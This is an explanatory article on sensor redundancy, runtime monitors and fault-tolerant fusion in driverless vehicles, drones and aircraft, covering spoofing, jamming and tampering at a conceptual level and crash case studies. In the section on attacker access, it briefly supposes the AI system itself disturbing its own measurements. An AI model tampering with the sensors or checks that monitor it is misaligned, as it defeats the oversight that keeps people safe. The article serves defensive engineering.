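# Sensor redundancy and real-time threat monitoring in AI-controlled physical systems

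## What do AI-controlled machines sense, and how can their sensors mislead them?

Sensor redundancy is the practice of giving a machine more than one way to measure the same thing, so that a second reading can expose a wrong one. Real-time threat monitoring goes with it: a component that engineers call a runtime monitor checks the machine during operation, and raises an alarm or triggers a safer mode when something looks wrong. Aircraft and industrial plants have relied on both for decades. Driverless cars, drones and robots need them at least as much, because their software turns readings into movement and there may be no person in between to notice that a reading is absurd. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list factory explosions, airplane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots among the incidents linked to wrong measurements. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge",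 security researchers' usual label for a survey that tries to put a field in order, so several works share the title.)

### What the sensors measure

A sensor outputs numbers, which software then interprets as, for example, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Xiao and colleagues divide a modern sensor into four parts: a transducer that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal, an interface that passes the numbers on, and a power supply. A wrong number can originate in any of these parts.

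Vehicles and drones rely mainly on six kinds of sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe five of them in *SoK*, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) add the wheel encoder in their own *SoK*.

| Sensor | What it measures | What commonly degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light across an image, from which software infers objects, lanes and signs | Darkness, glare, dirt |
| Lidar | Distance to many points, from the return time of laser pulses | Fog, heavy rain, snow |
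| Radar | Distance, relative speed and bearing, from radio echoes | Coarse resolution, though it copes well with fog and rain |
| GNSS receiver (GPS, Galileo and similar) | Position and time, from the arrival times of satellite signals | Tunnels, tall buildings, interference |
| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation | Small errors that build up over time |
| Wheel encoder | Wheel rotation, hence distance travelled | Slipping wheels, worn tyres |

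A driverless shuttle moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) might get its position from three sources: a GNSS receiver, the wheel and inertial sensors together, and a program that matches lidar measurements to a stored map. The second source uses dead reckoning, which adds up the shuttle's movement since its last known position. Dead reckoning is an attractive check on the other sources because it needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. If the wheel encoder overstates distance by 1%, the calculated position is 9 m wrong after a minute. An inertial sensor with a constant acceleration error $b$ does worse when used alone, since the position error grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$. With $b = 0.05$ m/s², the error is 2.5 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute. The shuttle therefore needs GNSS and the map to correct the drift, and each correction can introduce a false reading.

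### From a reading to a movement

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, writes the loop that all these machines share in a few lines. At step $k$ the machine has a true state $x_k$ (its position, speed and so on), which it cannot observe directly. Its sensors report

$$y_k = h(x_k, v_k),$$

where $v_k$ stands for measurement noise. An estimator combines past readings and commands into a state estimate $\hat{x}_k$, and a controller computes a command from the estimate and the current goal $r_k$:

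$$u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k).$$

The command moves the machine, the true state changes, and the sensors measure again. The controller works on the estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and has no access to the true state $x_k$. Khan and colleagues make the same point about driverless cars, where perception feeds planning and planning feeds control, so each module depends on correct output from the one before it.

Suppose the shuttle's estimator takes a weighted average of the three sources, with weights of 0.2 for GNSS, 0.3 for dead reckoning and 0.5 for lidar matching. (Real estimators adjust the weights continuously, but the effect is similar.) The shuttle is in the middle of its lane when the GNSS position shifts 3 m to the left and stays there. At the next update, the estimate moves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 m to the left. The controller then steers right to correct an offset that does not exist.

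It then gets worse. Dead reckoning starts from the previous estimate, which is already wrong, so it carries part of the error forward. Writing $e_k$ for the size of the error after update $k$,

$$e_{k+1} = 0.3\,e_k + 0.6,$$

which climbs from 0.6 m to 0.78 m and settles at about 0.86 m. A shuttle 2 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.75 m to spare on each side. It ends up over the line on the right while its own estimate shows it perfectly centred.

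Faulty lidar readings caused two Amazon delivery drones to shut off their motors in midair at a test range in Oregon on December 16, 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the first drone cutting power to its six propellers at 217 feet and the second doing the same at 183 feet four minutes later. The readings had led the software to register a landing, and it then stopped the motors, as it was designed to do after landing.

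The report blamed light rain combined with a software update that made the lidar more sensitive to it. The rain looks doubtful, because FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The false altitude reading is not in dispute. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB record, which lists the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

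An earlier model also had two metal prongs that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that this model confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. If so, the two unpressed prongs would have overridden a false landing signal from the lidar in mid-air. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that one system would have prevented an accident in another. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

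Not every false sensor reading has a physical consequence. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and examined the conditions, often many, that must hold for an error to have one. A false GNSS position matters only if it dominates the fusion with other sensors. In the shuttle, a GNSS weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2 would have made the offset harmless. A phantom vehicle in the lidar data must be close to force hard braking directly, and they consider phantoms within 5 m difficult to create against modern sensors. But later stages of processing can also amplify an error. If a more distant phantom persists and appears to move, the system may predict that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the planner may brake in response.

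An error in one sensor can also affect another through the machine's own behaviour. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, describe a case in which false inertial data trigger motion compensation in a working camera, which blurs the image and causes the object detector to misclassify what is in it. Their survey traces 103 possible routes from a spoofed sensor to a harmful action, 26 of which earlier work had demonstrated. I would not read the other 77 as working attacks, because the team derived them by tracing connections in a model of the system, and tested its own new methods on recorded data and in simulation.

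Both surveys cover machines built as this chain of separate modules and leave out those in which a single trained model, called a learned policy, turns sensor input directly into actions. Those machines run the same loop, but the policy may not produce an explicit position estimate that anyone can inspect.

### Faults and attacks

A fault is an unintended sensor error, such as a frozen, drifting or blocked reading. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a sensor report something false, or nothing at all. (Bulusu uses "fault" for both, and adds a third group in which the sensors are fine but the machine's model of itself is out of date, as when a drone picks up a payload that changes how it handles.)

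The distinction between faults and attacks matters mostly for the mathematics. Engineers usually model faults as random, with a known spread or rate. Suppose GNSS and lidar matching are each badly wrong in one minute out of 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both are then wrong together in about one minute in a million. That multiplication doesn't apply to an attack, because the attacker chooses the minute, can target both sensors if both are within reach, and can make their errors agree. Bulusu notes that attackers have also shaped false readings to match the noise that an estimator expects. A single reading doesn't show whether an error is deliberate, so slow drift from an attack can look identical to slow drift from wear.

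Attacks take three main forms:

- Spoofing means sending a sensor a forged signal that it accepts as real. Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of GPS here to its lack of signal authentication.
- Jamming means drowning a sensor's signal so that it gives no usable reading. Aircraft and ships already encounter both jamming and spoofing of GNSS.
- Tampering means altering the sensor, its surroundings or its data link so that its report no longer matches the world.

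Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey because they consider it crude and generally easy to detect. That is fair when assessing how precisely an attacker can steer a machine. But jamming can disable the one sensor whose data would have conflicted with a forged reading, and a shuttle without GNSS has only two sources of position left to compare.

### Redundancy and the two kinds of wrong alarm

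A machine can check a sensor reading in three ways. Identical redundancy compares it with a reading from a copy of the same sensor, such as a second GNSS receiver on the shuttle's roof. This catches a broken receiver, but both receivers may accept the same forged signal. Diverse redundancy compares it with a reading from a different kind of sensor, for example, when the shuttle checks GNSS against lidar matching. Analytical redundancy compares it with a value calculated from a model, and needs no extra hardware.

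The model for the shuttle can be very simple. It predicts that a tenth of a second after the last update, the shuttle will be 1.5 m further along the lane and no further left or right. If GNSS places the shuttle 3 m to the left of that position, the residual, which is the sensor's reading minus the model's prediction, is 3 m. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the residual exceeds a threshold.

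The monitor detects the shift with a threshold of 2 m, but with a threshold of 4 m the false reading triggers no alarm, which is a missed detection. For a given monitor, lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. At 2 m, for example, ordinary GNSS errors near tall buildings will sometimes be large enough to trigger a false alarm.

A false alarm from a safety check can cause a crash, as one did on October 28, 2021. A driverless test car from Pony.ai was driving in Fremont, California, when a location check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a position mismatch and shut the driving system down, although the car's position was correct. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Nobody was hurt. At the shuttle's speed, a vehicle travels more than 37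 m in two and a half seconds.

### What the attacker can reach

Which protections work depends on what the attacker can access. We distinguish four levels of access, but a higher level doesn't always include the abilities of a lower one. For example, a mechanic who can unbolt a sensor may not know how to forge a satellite signal. Research on sensor attacks concentrates on the first two levels. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the machine's settings or install software. Xiao and colleagues find that most studies assume the attacker has no physical access to the sensor, though they often assume some knowledge gained from an identical device.

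The first level is the surrounding scene. An attacker might put a sticker on a road sign or leave an oddly shaped object by the road. Signal authentication, encryption and tamper seals don't detect the attack, because every sensor is working and every message is genuine. Adding identical sensors doesn't help either, because three cameras all record the same sticker. Combining different kinds of sources works better. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, an altered sign leads to a traffic violation only under certain conditions, one of which is that the car has no map data to contradict the camera.

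At the second level, the attacker interferes with the signal itself, using forged satellite transmissions, laser light aimed at a lidar, or sound that disturbs an inertial sensor. The false value enters before the sensor digitises the signal, so an encrypted link to the computer delivers it intact. A sealed housing makes no difference to a signal that arrives through the air. Authenticating the incoming signal can still help, where authentication exists, as can comparing the reading with sensors or models that the forged signal does not affect.

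An attacker with access to a sensor or its data link can get around some of these defenses. Authenticating satellite signals doesn't help if the attacker changes the position after the receiver calculates it. Bulusu's examples include false messages on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units, and the replay of old sensor updates over Modbus, an industrial protocol. If one network carries several sensors' readings, the attacker may be able to rewrite them all consistently, which defeats diverse redundancy and possibly the analytical check too. Message authentication protects the link, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the sensor that signs the messages.

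The last level is the controlling software, where an attacker can change the state estimate, the threshold or the alarm without touching any sensor. Checks that run on the same computer are then unreliable, however many sensors they use. Protection has to come from outside that computer, for example from a separate computer with its own sensor and its own way to stop the machine. The same applies when the AI system itself, rather than an intruder, disturbs its measurements.

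## How many sensors does it take to outvote a false one?

Suppose the shuttle has two sensors that measure how far it has travelled along its route, and one reports 100 m while the other reports 108 m. At least one is wrong, but the two readings alone don't show which. If a third sensor reports 101 m, the 108 m reading is the false one, as long as no more than one of the three sensors is wrong. Two sensors are therefore enough to reveal a false reading, but correcting it takes a third.

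The same counting works for larger numbers. If at most $f$ sensors are false, whether through a fault or an attack, $f+1$ sensors are enough to detect the error, because at least one is correct and its reading will disagree with the false ones. Correcting the error takes $2f+1$ sensors, because with only $2f$ the false half could agree on 108 m while the correct half reports 100 m. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove that sensors in a much wider class of systems can also detect twice as many attacks as they can correct. Detection may be enough for a shuttle, which can stop, but a drone in mid-air usually needs the right value.

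### Majority and median

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes the classic arrangement, called n-modular redundancy, in which $n$ independent sources feed a voter that outputs the majority value. This masks up to $f$ false values when $n \ge 2f+1$. The two-out-of-three landing check reported for Amazon's earlier drone used this kind of vote.

A majority vote suits yes-or-no readings such as "landed". It works poorly for distances, because two correct sensors will report slightly different values, such as 100.2 m and 100.9 m, and then no value has a majority. The median (the middle value after sorting) avoids this problem. If at most $f$ of $2f+1$ readings are false, at least $f+1$ are correct. The median has only $f$ readings below it and $f$ above, so the correct readings cannot all lie on one side of it. An attacker who controls one sensor out of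 three can shift the median, but only within the range of the two correct readings.

Unlike the median, the mean has no protection against a single false reading. For readings of 100, 101 and 108 m, the median is 101 m and the mean is 103 m. If the false sensor reports 1,000 m instead of 108 m, the median is still 101 m, but the mean rises to about 400 m.

### One voter or several computers

These counts assume a single voter that receives every reading and works correctly. If it fails, the vote is worthless, so designers often run several computers side by side, but a false sensor can then make the computers disagree. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) models a false sensor as one that can report different values to different computers, while a correct sensor reports the same value to all of them. Suppose two correct sensors report 100 m and 104 m, and the false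 one reports 98 m to computer A and 106 m to computer B. Computer A gets a median of 100 m and computer B gets 104 m. Although both computers followed the rule, one may command the brakes while the other doesn't.

The computers first have to agree on what each sensor reported. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this in 1982 as the problem of the Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors who send conflicting messages. Without signed messages, agreement requires at least $3f+1$ participants, meaning sensors or computers that send or relay messages, when $f$ of them may be faulty.

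One sensor and two computers cannot guarantee agreement if any one of the three may be false. Suppose the sensor sends 98 m to computer A and 106 m to computer B, and the computers then exchange the values they received. B cannot determine whether the sensor sent two different values or A relayed the wrong one. B has to keep the 106 m it received directly, in case A is false. A has to keep 98 m for the same reason, so they never agree. A third computer fixes this. If the sensor is false, all three computers end up comparing the same three values, so they can agree, and if one computer is false, the other two outvote it.

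One trusted voter therefore needs three sensors to correct one false reading, while Byzantine agreement needs four participants to tolerate one false member. Signatures remove the need for the fourth participant. If the sensor signs its reports, A can forward the signed 98 m reading to B. A could not have forged the signature, so B can be sure that the sensor sent two different values.

### Marzullo's intervals

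In Marzullo's own method, each sensor reports an interval because no sensor is exact. A correct sensor's interval contains the true value. The designer sets a limit $f$ on how many of the $n$ sensors can be false, so at least $n-f$ intervals must contain the true value. The method finds the lowest and highest points that at least $n-f$ intervals cover and returns everything between them.

Suppose the shuttle's three sensors report 98–102 m, 99–103 m and 107–109 m, and at most one of them is false. The method finds the lowest and highest points that at least two intervals cover. The lowest is 99 m, where the second interval begins, and the highest is 102 m, where the first ends, so the result is 99–102 m. Any sensor whose interval lies entirely outside the result must be false, which here means the third sensor. The computation is fast, since its slowest step is sorting the endpoints.

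Now suppose two sensors are false and agree with each other. They report 107–109 m and 106–110 m, the correct sensor reports 98–102 m, and the method still allows for only one false sensor. Two intervals overlap only between 107 and 109 m, so the method returns that range, which excludes the true position. It then flags the correct sensor as false. The width of the result doesn't reveal the error, because at 2 m it is narrower than the 3 m range the method returned when it was right.

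Raising the limit to two would keep the true position in the result. But the method would then accept any point that a single interval covers and return 98–110 m, a 12 m range that is too wide to be much use for stopping at a platform.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the result always contains the true value if no more than $f$ sensors are false. That guarantee says nothing about width. Marzullo gives two bounds for it:

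- If $f$ is less than half of $n$, the result is no wider than the $(2f+1)$-th narrowest of all the intervals.
- If $f$ is less than a third of $n$, the result is no wider than the $(f+1)$-th narrowest of the correct intervals.

With three sensors and $f=1$, the first bound is the width of the widest interval. Rushby points out that this interval may belong to a false sensor, which makes the bound less useful. Say the correct sensors report 98–102 m and 101–105 m, and a false one reports 90–115 m. At least two intervals cover every point from 98 to 105 m, so the result is 7 m wide, although each correct sensor's interval is only 4 m wide. Adding a fourth, correct sensor that reports 100–104 m raises the required overlap to three intervals and narrows the result to 100–104 m. The $3f+1$ here resembles the Byzantine requirement, but it concerns the width of an interval at a single voter, not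 agreement between computers.

Rushby also points out that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump, a practical defect Lamport had noticed earlier. With the earlier correct readings of 98–102 m and 99–103 m, and a third sensor reporting 103.1–105.1 m, the result is 99–102 m. If the third reading drifts down by 0.2 m, it slightly overlaps the second interval, and the result becomes 99–103 m. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the controller as a "thump" and endanger the machine.

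Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier's alternative avoids the jump by taking the $(f+1)$-th largest lower end and the $(f+1)$-th smallest upper end, which gives 99–103 m both before and after the drift. Its interval always contains Marzullo's, so it is just as safe, though sometimes wider.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which Richard Brooks and S. S. Iyengar published in 1996, adapts the interval idea to several computers that exchange readings. Each computer finds the regions that at least $n-f$ intervals cover and averages the regions' midpoints, giving more weight to regions that more intervals cover. The shuttle's first set of readings has one such region, 99–102 m, so the estimate is 100.5 m. False sensors can still make the computers' answers differ slightly. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which Brooks and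 Iyengar co-wrote, uses "precision" to mean the largest disagreement that faulty inputs can cause. A controller may need only close agreement between the computers to act consistently, even if the shared value is a little off.

### Sensors that measure different quantities

Voting needs several readings of the same quantity. The shuttle's wheel encoder gives its speed and its GNSS receiver gives its position, so their readings cannot be compared directly. A model of the shuttle's motion connects them by multiplying speed by elapsed time and adding the result to the current position to get the next one.

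Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, write the model as

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + a(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state (position and speed), $u$ the commands and $y$ the readings. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves, $B$ how the commands affect it, and $C$ what each sensor measures. The vector $a$ is the attack. Its entries are zero for sensors the attacker can't reach and can have any size or pattern for the others. Recovering $x$ despite $a$ is called secure state estimation.

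A system is observable if its sensor readings over a short period determine its state. GNSS alone makes the shuttle observable, since two successive positions also give the speed. The wheel encoder alone does not, because its speed readings would be the same wherever the shuttle started. A system is $s$-sparse observable if it stays observable after any $s$ sensors are removed.

Shoukry and Tabuada prove that, without noise, an algorithm can always recover the state under attacks on up to $s$ sensors if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in voting, where $s$ false sensors can tie with $s$ correct ones.

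Suppose the condition fails. Then two different states, $x$ and $x'$, produce identical readings on every sensor outside some set of $2s$ sensors. Split that set into two groups of $s$, F and G. In one situation, the true state is $x$, and the attacker makes group F report what it would report in $x'$. In another, the true state is $x'$, and the attacker makes group G report what it would report in $x$. In both situations, group F's readings match $x'$, group G's match $x$, and the remaining sensors' readings match either state. The two situations therefore produce the same readings, so no algorithm can tell which state is true, however much computing power it has.

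Conversely, if two different states could each explain the readings with at most $s$ attacked sensors, then removing both sets of supposedly attacked sensors would leave sensors that fit both states, which $2s$-sparse observability rules out. No system can guarantee recovery once an attacker controls half of its sensors, because removing $2s$ sensors then removes all of them.

Having more than $2s$ sensors is necessary but not sufficient. If the shuttle has GNSS, lidar matching and a wheel encoder, and the attacker controls one of them, it fails the test because removing GNSS and lidar leaves only the encoder, which cannot determine position. If GNSS places the shuttle a constant 8 m ahead of the lidar position, the encoder's speed is consistent with both, so it cannot be used to identify the false one. Fixing this requires a third independent source of position, since even ten more encoders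 would only measure speed.

A trusted starting position, which the theorem does not assume, would let dead reckoning break the tie at first, but within a minute the drift from a 1% encoder error would exceed the 8 m in dispute. The shuttle can still detect the attack because it stays observable after the loss of any one sensor.

In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on a model of a small ground vehicle with one GPS receiver and two wheel encoders. The vehicle had to follow a square path with 5 m sides while an attacker alternated between the left and right encoders. The attacker used random noise, then a sudden offset followed by a steady drift, and finally a replay of earlier speeds. The software identified the attacked encoder and kept a usable estimate of position and speed. This result doesn't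 extend to attacks on the GPS receiver, because the vehicle had no other measure of position, and by the team's theorem no algorithm could have recovered the vehicle's position.

### What noise changes

Sensor noise makes even correct readings differ, so the software can't treat every mismatch as suspicious. It has to decide how much disagreement to attribute to noise.

*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to choose which sensors to use by checking their readings over a time window. Suppose an attacker controls at most $k$ of $p$ sensors. The software runs a separate Kalman filter, a standard estimator that weighs predictions against new readings according to their expected noise, on every group of $p-k$ sensors. It then checks whether each sensor's residuals, the differences between its actual and predicted readings, are small enough over that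 window to be explained by noise alone, and uses a group whose sensors all pass.

That group may still contain an attacked sensor. In the simplest case, where every sensor measures the same single quantity, this does little harm. With $p > 2k$, any group of $p-k$ sensors includes at least one correct sensor, and an estimate that remains consistent with that sensor cannot stay far from the true value for long. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) relies on the same counting argument.

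Mishra and colleagues also prove that their guarantee is the best possible. Over a long enough window, the average squared error is almost certainly no worse than a Kalman filter would achieve with the least informative group of $p-k$ correct sensors. No method can guarantee better, because an attacker could make its $k$ sensors report zero and contribute nothing. The need for a long window is a drawback for a vehicle. If the check needed 100 readings at ten per second, a shuttle at 15 m/s would travel 150 m before the check finished.

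Lee and colleagues bound the error in a different way, for noise that never exceeds a known size $v_{\max}$. With up to $q$ attacked sensors out of $p$,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \frac{(\vartheta + 1)\sqrt{p-2q}}{\rho}\; v_{\max},$$

where $\vartheta$ is a constant that depends on the system, and $\rho$ measures how firmly the weakest group of $p-2q$ sensors pins down the state. Sparse observability only guarantees that $\rho$ isn't zero. It can still be tiny. A position sensor accurate to ±1 m formally reveals the shuttle's speed from two readings a tenth of a second apart, but the error in that speed could reach 20 m/s. Ten seconds between the readings would bring it down to 0.2 m/s, if the speed stayed constant.

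A safety guarantee can also fail abruptly when the error grows smoothly with noise. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes this point about the learned control of radio networks, and it applies equally to the shuttle. With its 0.75 m margin, the shuttle stays in its lane if the sideways error is 0.7 m but may leave it if the error is 0.8 m.

### Searching for the attacked sensors

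Trying every group of sensors that might be correct is easy for a shuttle with four sensors but impractical for a plant with dozens. Mishra and colleagues' method needs three filters for three sensors with one attacked, but 167,960 for 20 sensors with nine attacked. For 60 sensors with 20 attacked, it would need about four quadrillion.

Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparsity in control problems* that optimisation problems of this type are usually intractable, so engineers commonly either replace the problem with an easier approximation or use a rule of thumb such as greedy search. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues found that one such approximation gave wrong answers in several of their tests, which is a serious drawback in software that decides which sensors to trust.

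Some cases have an exact shortcut. Lee and colleagues show that it is enough to calculate a candidate state from each group of $p-r$ sensors, for any $r$ from $q$ to $2q$, and count how many sensors contradict it. Without noise, only the true state has $q$ or fewer contradictions. For 20 sensors with nine attacked, $r$ can be 18, so there are only 190 groups, each with two sensors. But the shortcut doesn't help for 60 sensors with 20 attacked, because every allowed group size gives at least as many groups as before.

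Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues take another route and use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false choices that meet a list of logical conditions. The search runs in a loop:

1. The solver proposes which sensors are attack-free, within the limit on attacked sensors.
2. A second program checks whether a single state fits all the readings from those sensors.
3. If none fits, it looks for a small subset that already conflicts, and adds the rule that at least one sensor in this subset is under attack.
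4. The solver makes a new proposal that obeys all the rules so far.

The time savings come from the third step. Once the solver finds that sensors 2, 5 and 9 cannot all be right, it skips the many combinations that treat all three as correct. In simulations, using these small conflicts cut the number of rounds by a factor of 50 on average, compared with ruling out one proposal at a time. A second kind of rule, which marks a group of agreeing sensors as safe, raised the factor to 75 but requires a stronger form of observability.

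These are averages, and the small conflicts hardly improve the worst case. For 60 sensors with up to 20 attacked, the team's formulas allow roughly eight quadrillion rounds either way. A machine that must react within a fixed time needs a fallback in case the search takes too long.

### A known limit and a correct model

Every result so far depends on a limit ($f$, $s$, $q$ or $k$) that the designer has to supply. Failure records can suggest a limit for faults, but only if the sensors fail independently, as Marzullo's method requires, and one cause can disable several at once. Attacks have no failure rate from which to estimate a limit, and an attacker on a shared network may reach every sensor.

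Sometimes the readings show that the limit on the number of false sensors is too low. If three sensors report 98–102 m, 104–106 m and 108–110 m, no point lies in two intervals, so at least two sensors must be false. This check works only when the false sensors disagree, and an attacker who controls two sensors can easily make them agree.

The theory also assumes that the attacker can reach only a fixed set of sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada let the attacker switch among these sensors at will, but they all count towards $s$, even if the attacker uses only one at a time. A longer window averages out more noise, but it also gives the attacker time to interfere with more sensors.

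Even Marzullo's simple intervals depend on a model, and that model must also be right. Suppose a lidar position of 98–102 m is 0.2 seconds old by the time the software uses it. If the shuttle moves forward at no more than 15 m/s, the interval must grow to 98–105 m to remain correct. A designer who assumed a top speed of 10 m/s would extend it only to 98–104 m. If the shuttle was at 101.5 m and moving at 15 m/s, it is now at 104.5 m, outside the interval. The sensor worked correctly, but it now counts as the one false sensor that the design allowed for.

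Wider error margins prevent this, but they also give an attacker more room to hide a false reading. Tighter margins need a better model, which is hard to get for a vehicle in traffic. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues kept their vehicle's equations linear by having it drive only in straight lines and stop completely before each turn.

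## Why do redundant sensors sometimes fail together?

A two-out-of-three vote gives the wrong answer when two of the sensors are wrong in the same way. This is very rare if the sensors fail independently, but much more frequent if a single cause can disable or mislead several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, the same ice can affect all three speed sensors on an aircraft.

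### The beta-factor model

Suppose each of the shuttle's three position sensors fails with probability $p = 0.0001$ in any given hour, and technicians repair every failure before the next hour begins. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail in the same hour is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about 3 in 100 million. The first term covers the three possible pairs, and the second covers all three sensors failing.

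The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, splits each sensor's failures into two groups. A fraction $\beta$ comes from shared causes that take out all three sensors together, and the rest are independent. The probability of losing at least two sensors is then roughly

$$P \approx \beta p + 3\,[(1-\beta)\,p]^2.$$

If 5% of failures are shared, the shared-failure term is 5 in a million, more than 180 times the independent-failure term of about 2.7 in 100 million. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each driving ten hours a day, would lose two or more sensors on the same shuttle about every 20 days. If all failures were independent, this would happen about once every nine years.

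Adding copies of the sensor hardly helps. With five sensors, three have to fail before the vote goes wrong, so the independent term drops to about 1 in 100 billion, but the shared term is still 5 in a million. That is 20 times better than a single sensor, and extra copies can't improve on it while $\beta$ stays at 5%. With the original three sensors, the shared term is larger than the independent term unless fewer than about 3 in every 10,000 failures are shared.

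$\beta$ is hard to know that precisely. An operator that has recorded 20 failures might have seen one shared failure, or none. Engineers therefore often estimate it from a checklist of design features, such as whether the sensors have separate cables. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes such a checklist, which typically gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors.

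The model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause affects every sensor, but some causes affect only two of the three. It treats a dead sensor the same as one stuck at a believable value, even though the stuck one is much harder to notice.

Four aircraft cases show how this happens. All involved conventional automatic controls, which used no machine learning and followed rules that engineers had written.

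### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 that crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009 measured airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe fed a separate computer. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one speed strayed too far from the other two, the computers dropped it and averaged the rest, and if those two then disagreed, they rejected both. They also stopped relying on the resulting speed if it fell by more than 30 knots in one second, which could catch several probes failing together.

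The probes had heaters, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can clear them. The BEA considers this the likely reason the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode with fewer protections against stalling.

The computers had detected the problem. The left-hand speed was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. But one of the copilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false reading, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA's list of causes begins with the inconsistent speeds, but the other five items concern the crew's actions, so the crash can't be blamed on the probes alone.

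The stall warning also stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It sounded for 54 seconds, then went silent when the recorded speeds became invalid. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning came back.

A fourth Pitot probe would have been exposed to the same ice. A machine needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the lost measurement, such as inertial sensors, which need no outside air. A monitor should also never treat missing data as a sign that the danger has passed.

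### XL Airways Germany 888T

An Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on November 27, 2008, during a check flight before its return to its owner, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering these sensors. *Hands across the sea*, by the BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011), describes how water inside two of them froze during the cruise and stopped both at the same position. The recorded values were 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to extracts from the official report reproduced by the pilot and writer Albright. Both were normal for cruising flight, so the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning of the blockage.

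The crew then tested the automatic stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's programme put this check at 14,000 feet. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did because the two frozen sensors still showed a safe angle. The stall warning sounded, which the investigators took as evidence that the third sensor was working. The captain responded, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface fully nose-up, and he lost control when he added power.

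The same fault produced the opposite danger on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board in November 2014. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, two angle sensors stuck at around 4.5 degrees as the aircraft climbed away from Bilbao. The stall protection acts at smaller angles as speed increases, and the limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The protection therefore pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The computers then rejected the third sensor, the only one working, because its reading differed from the other two.

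The crew stopped the descent by holding the control stick back. They first switched off the unit connected to the working sensor, as technicians on the ground had suggested, but that changed nothing. The technicians then worked out from the transmitted values that the other two sensors might be frozen, and the crew solved the problem by switching off a unit connected to one of them.

Both flights show that two sensors can agree because both have stopped responding to real changes. A monitor can check whether a reading changes as it should given the aircraft's speed and movement. The XL Airways aircraft had a check of this kind. It calculated its weight from the angle of attack and compared the result with its take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The two didn't match, and the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. A message about the angle-of-attack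 sensors would have been more useful.

In the US, the FAA has since ordered new flight-control computers that are better at detecting several blocked angle sensors at once. A European directive, EASA's *Navigation*, covers replacing the sensors.

### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down twice, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. Only one of its three air data units was faulty. Taking the median of the three units' readings would have ignored the faulty one, but Airbus had moved away from that method because it can fail when units share an error.

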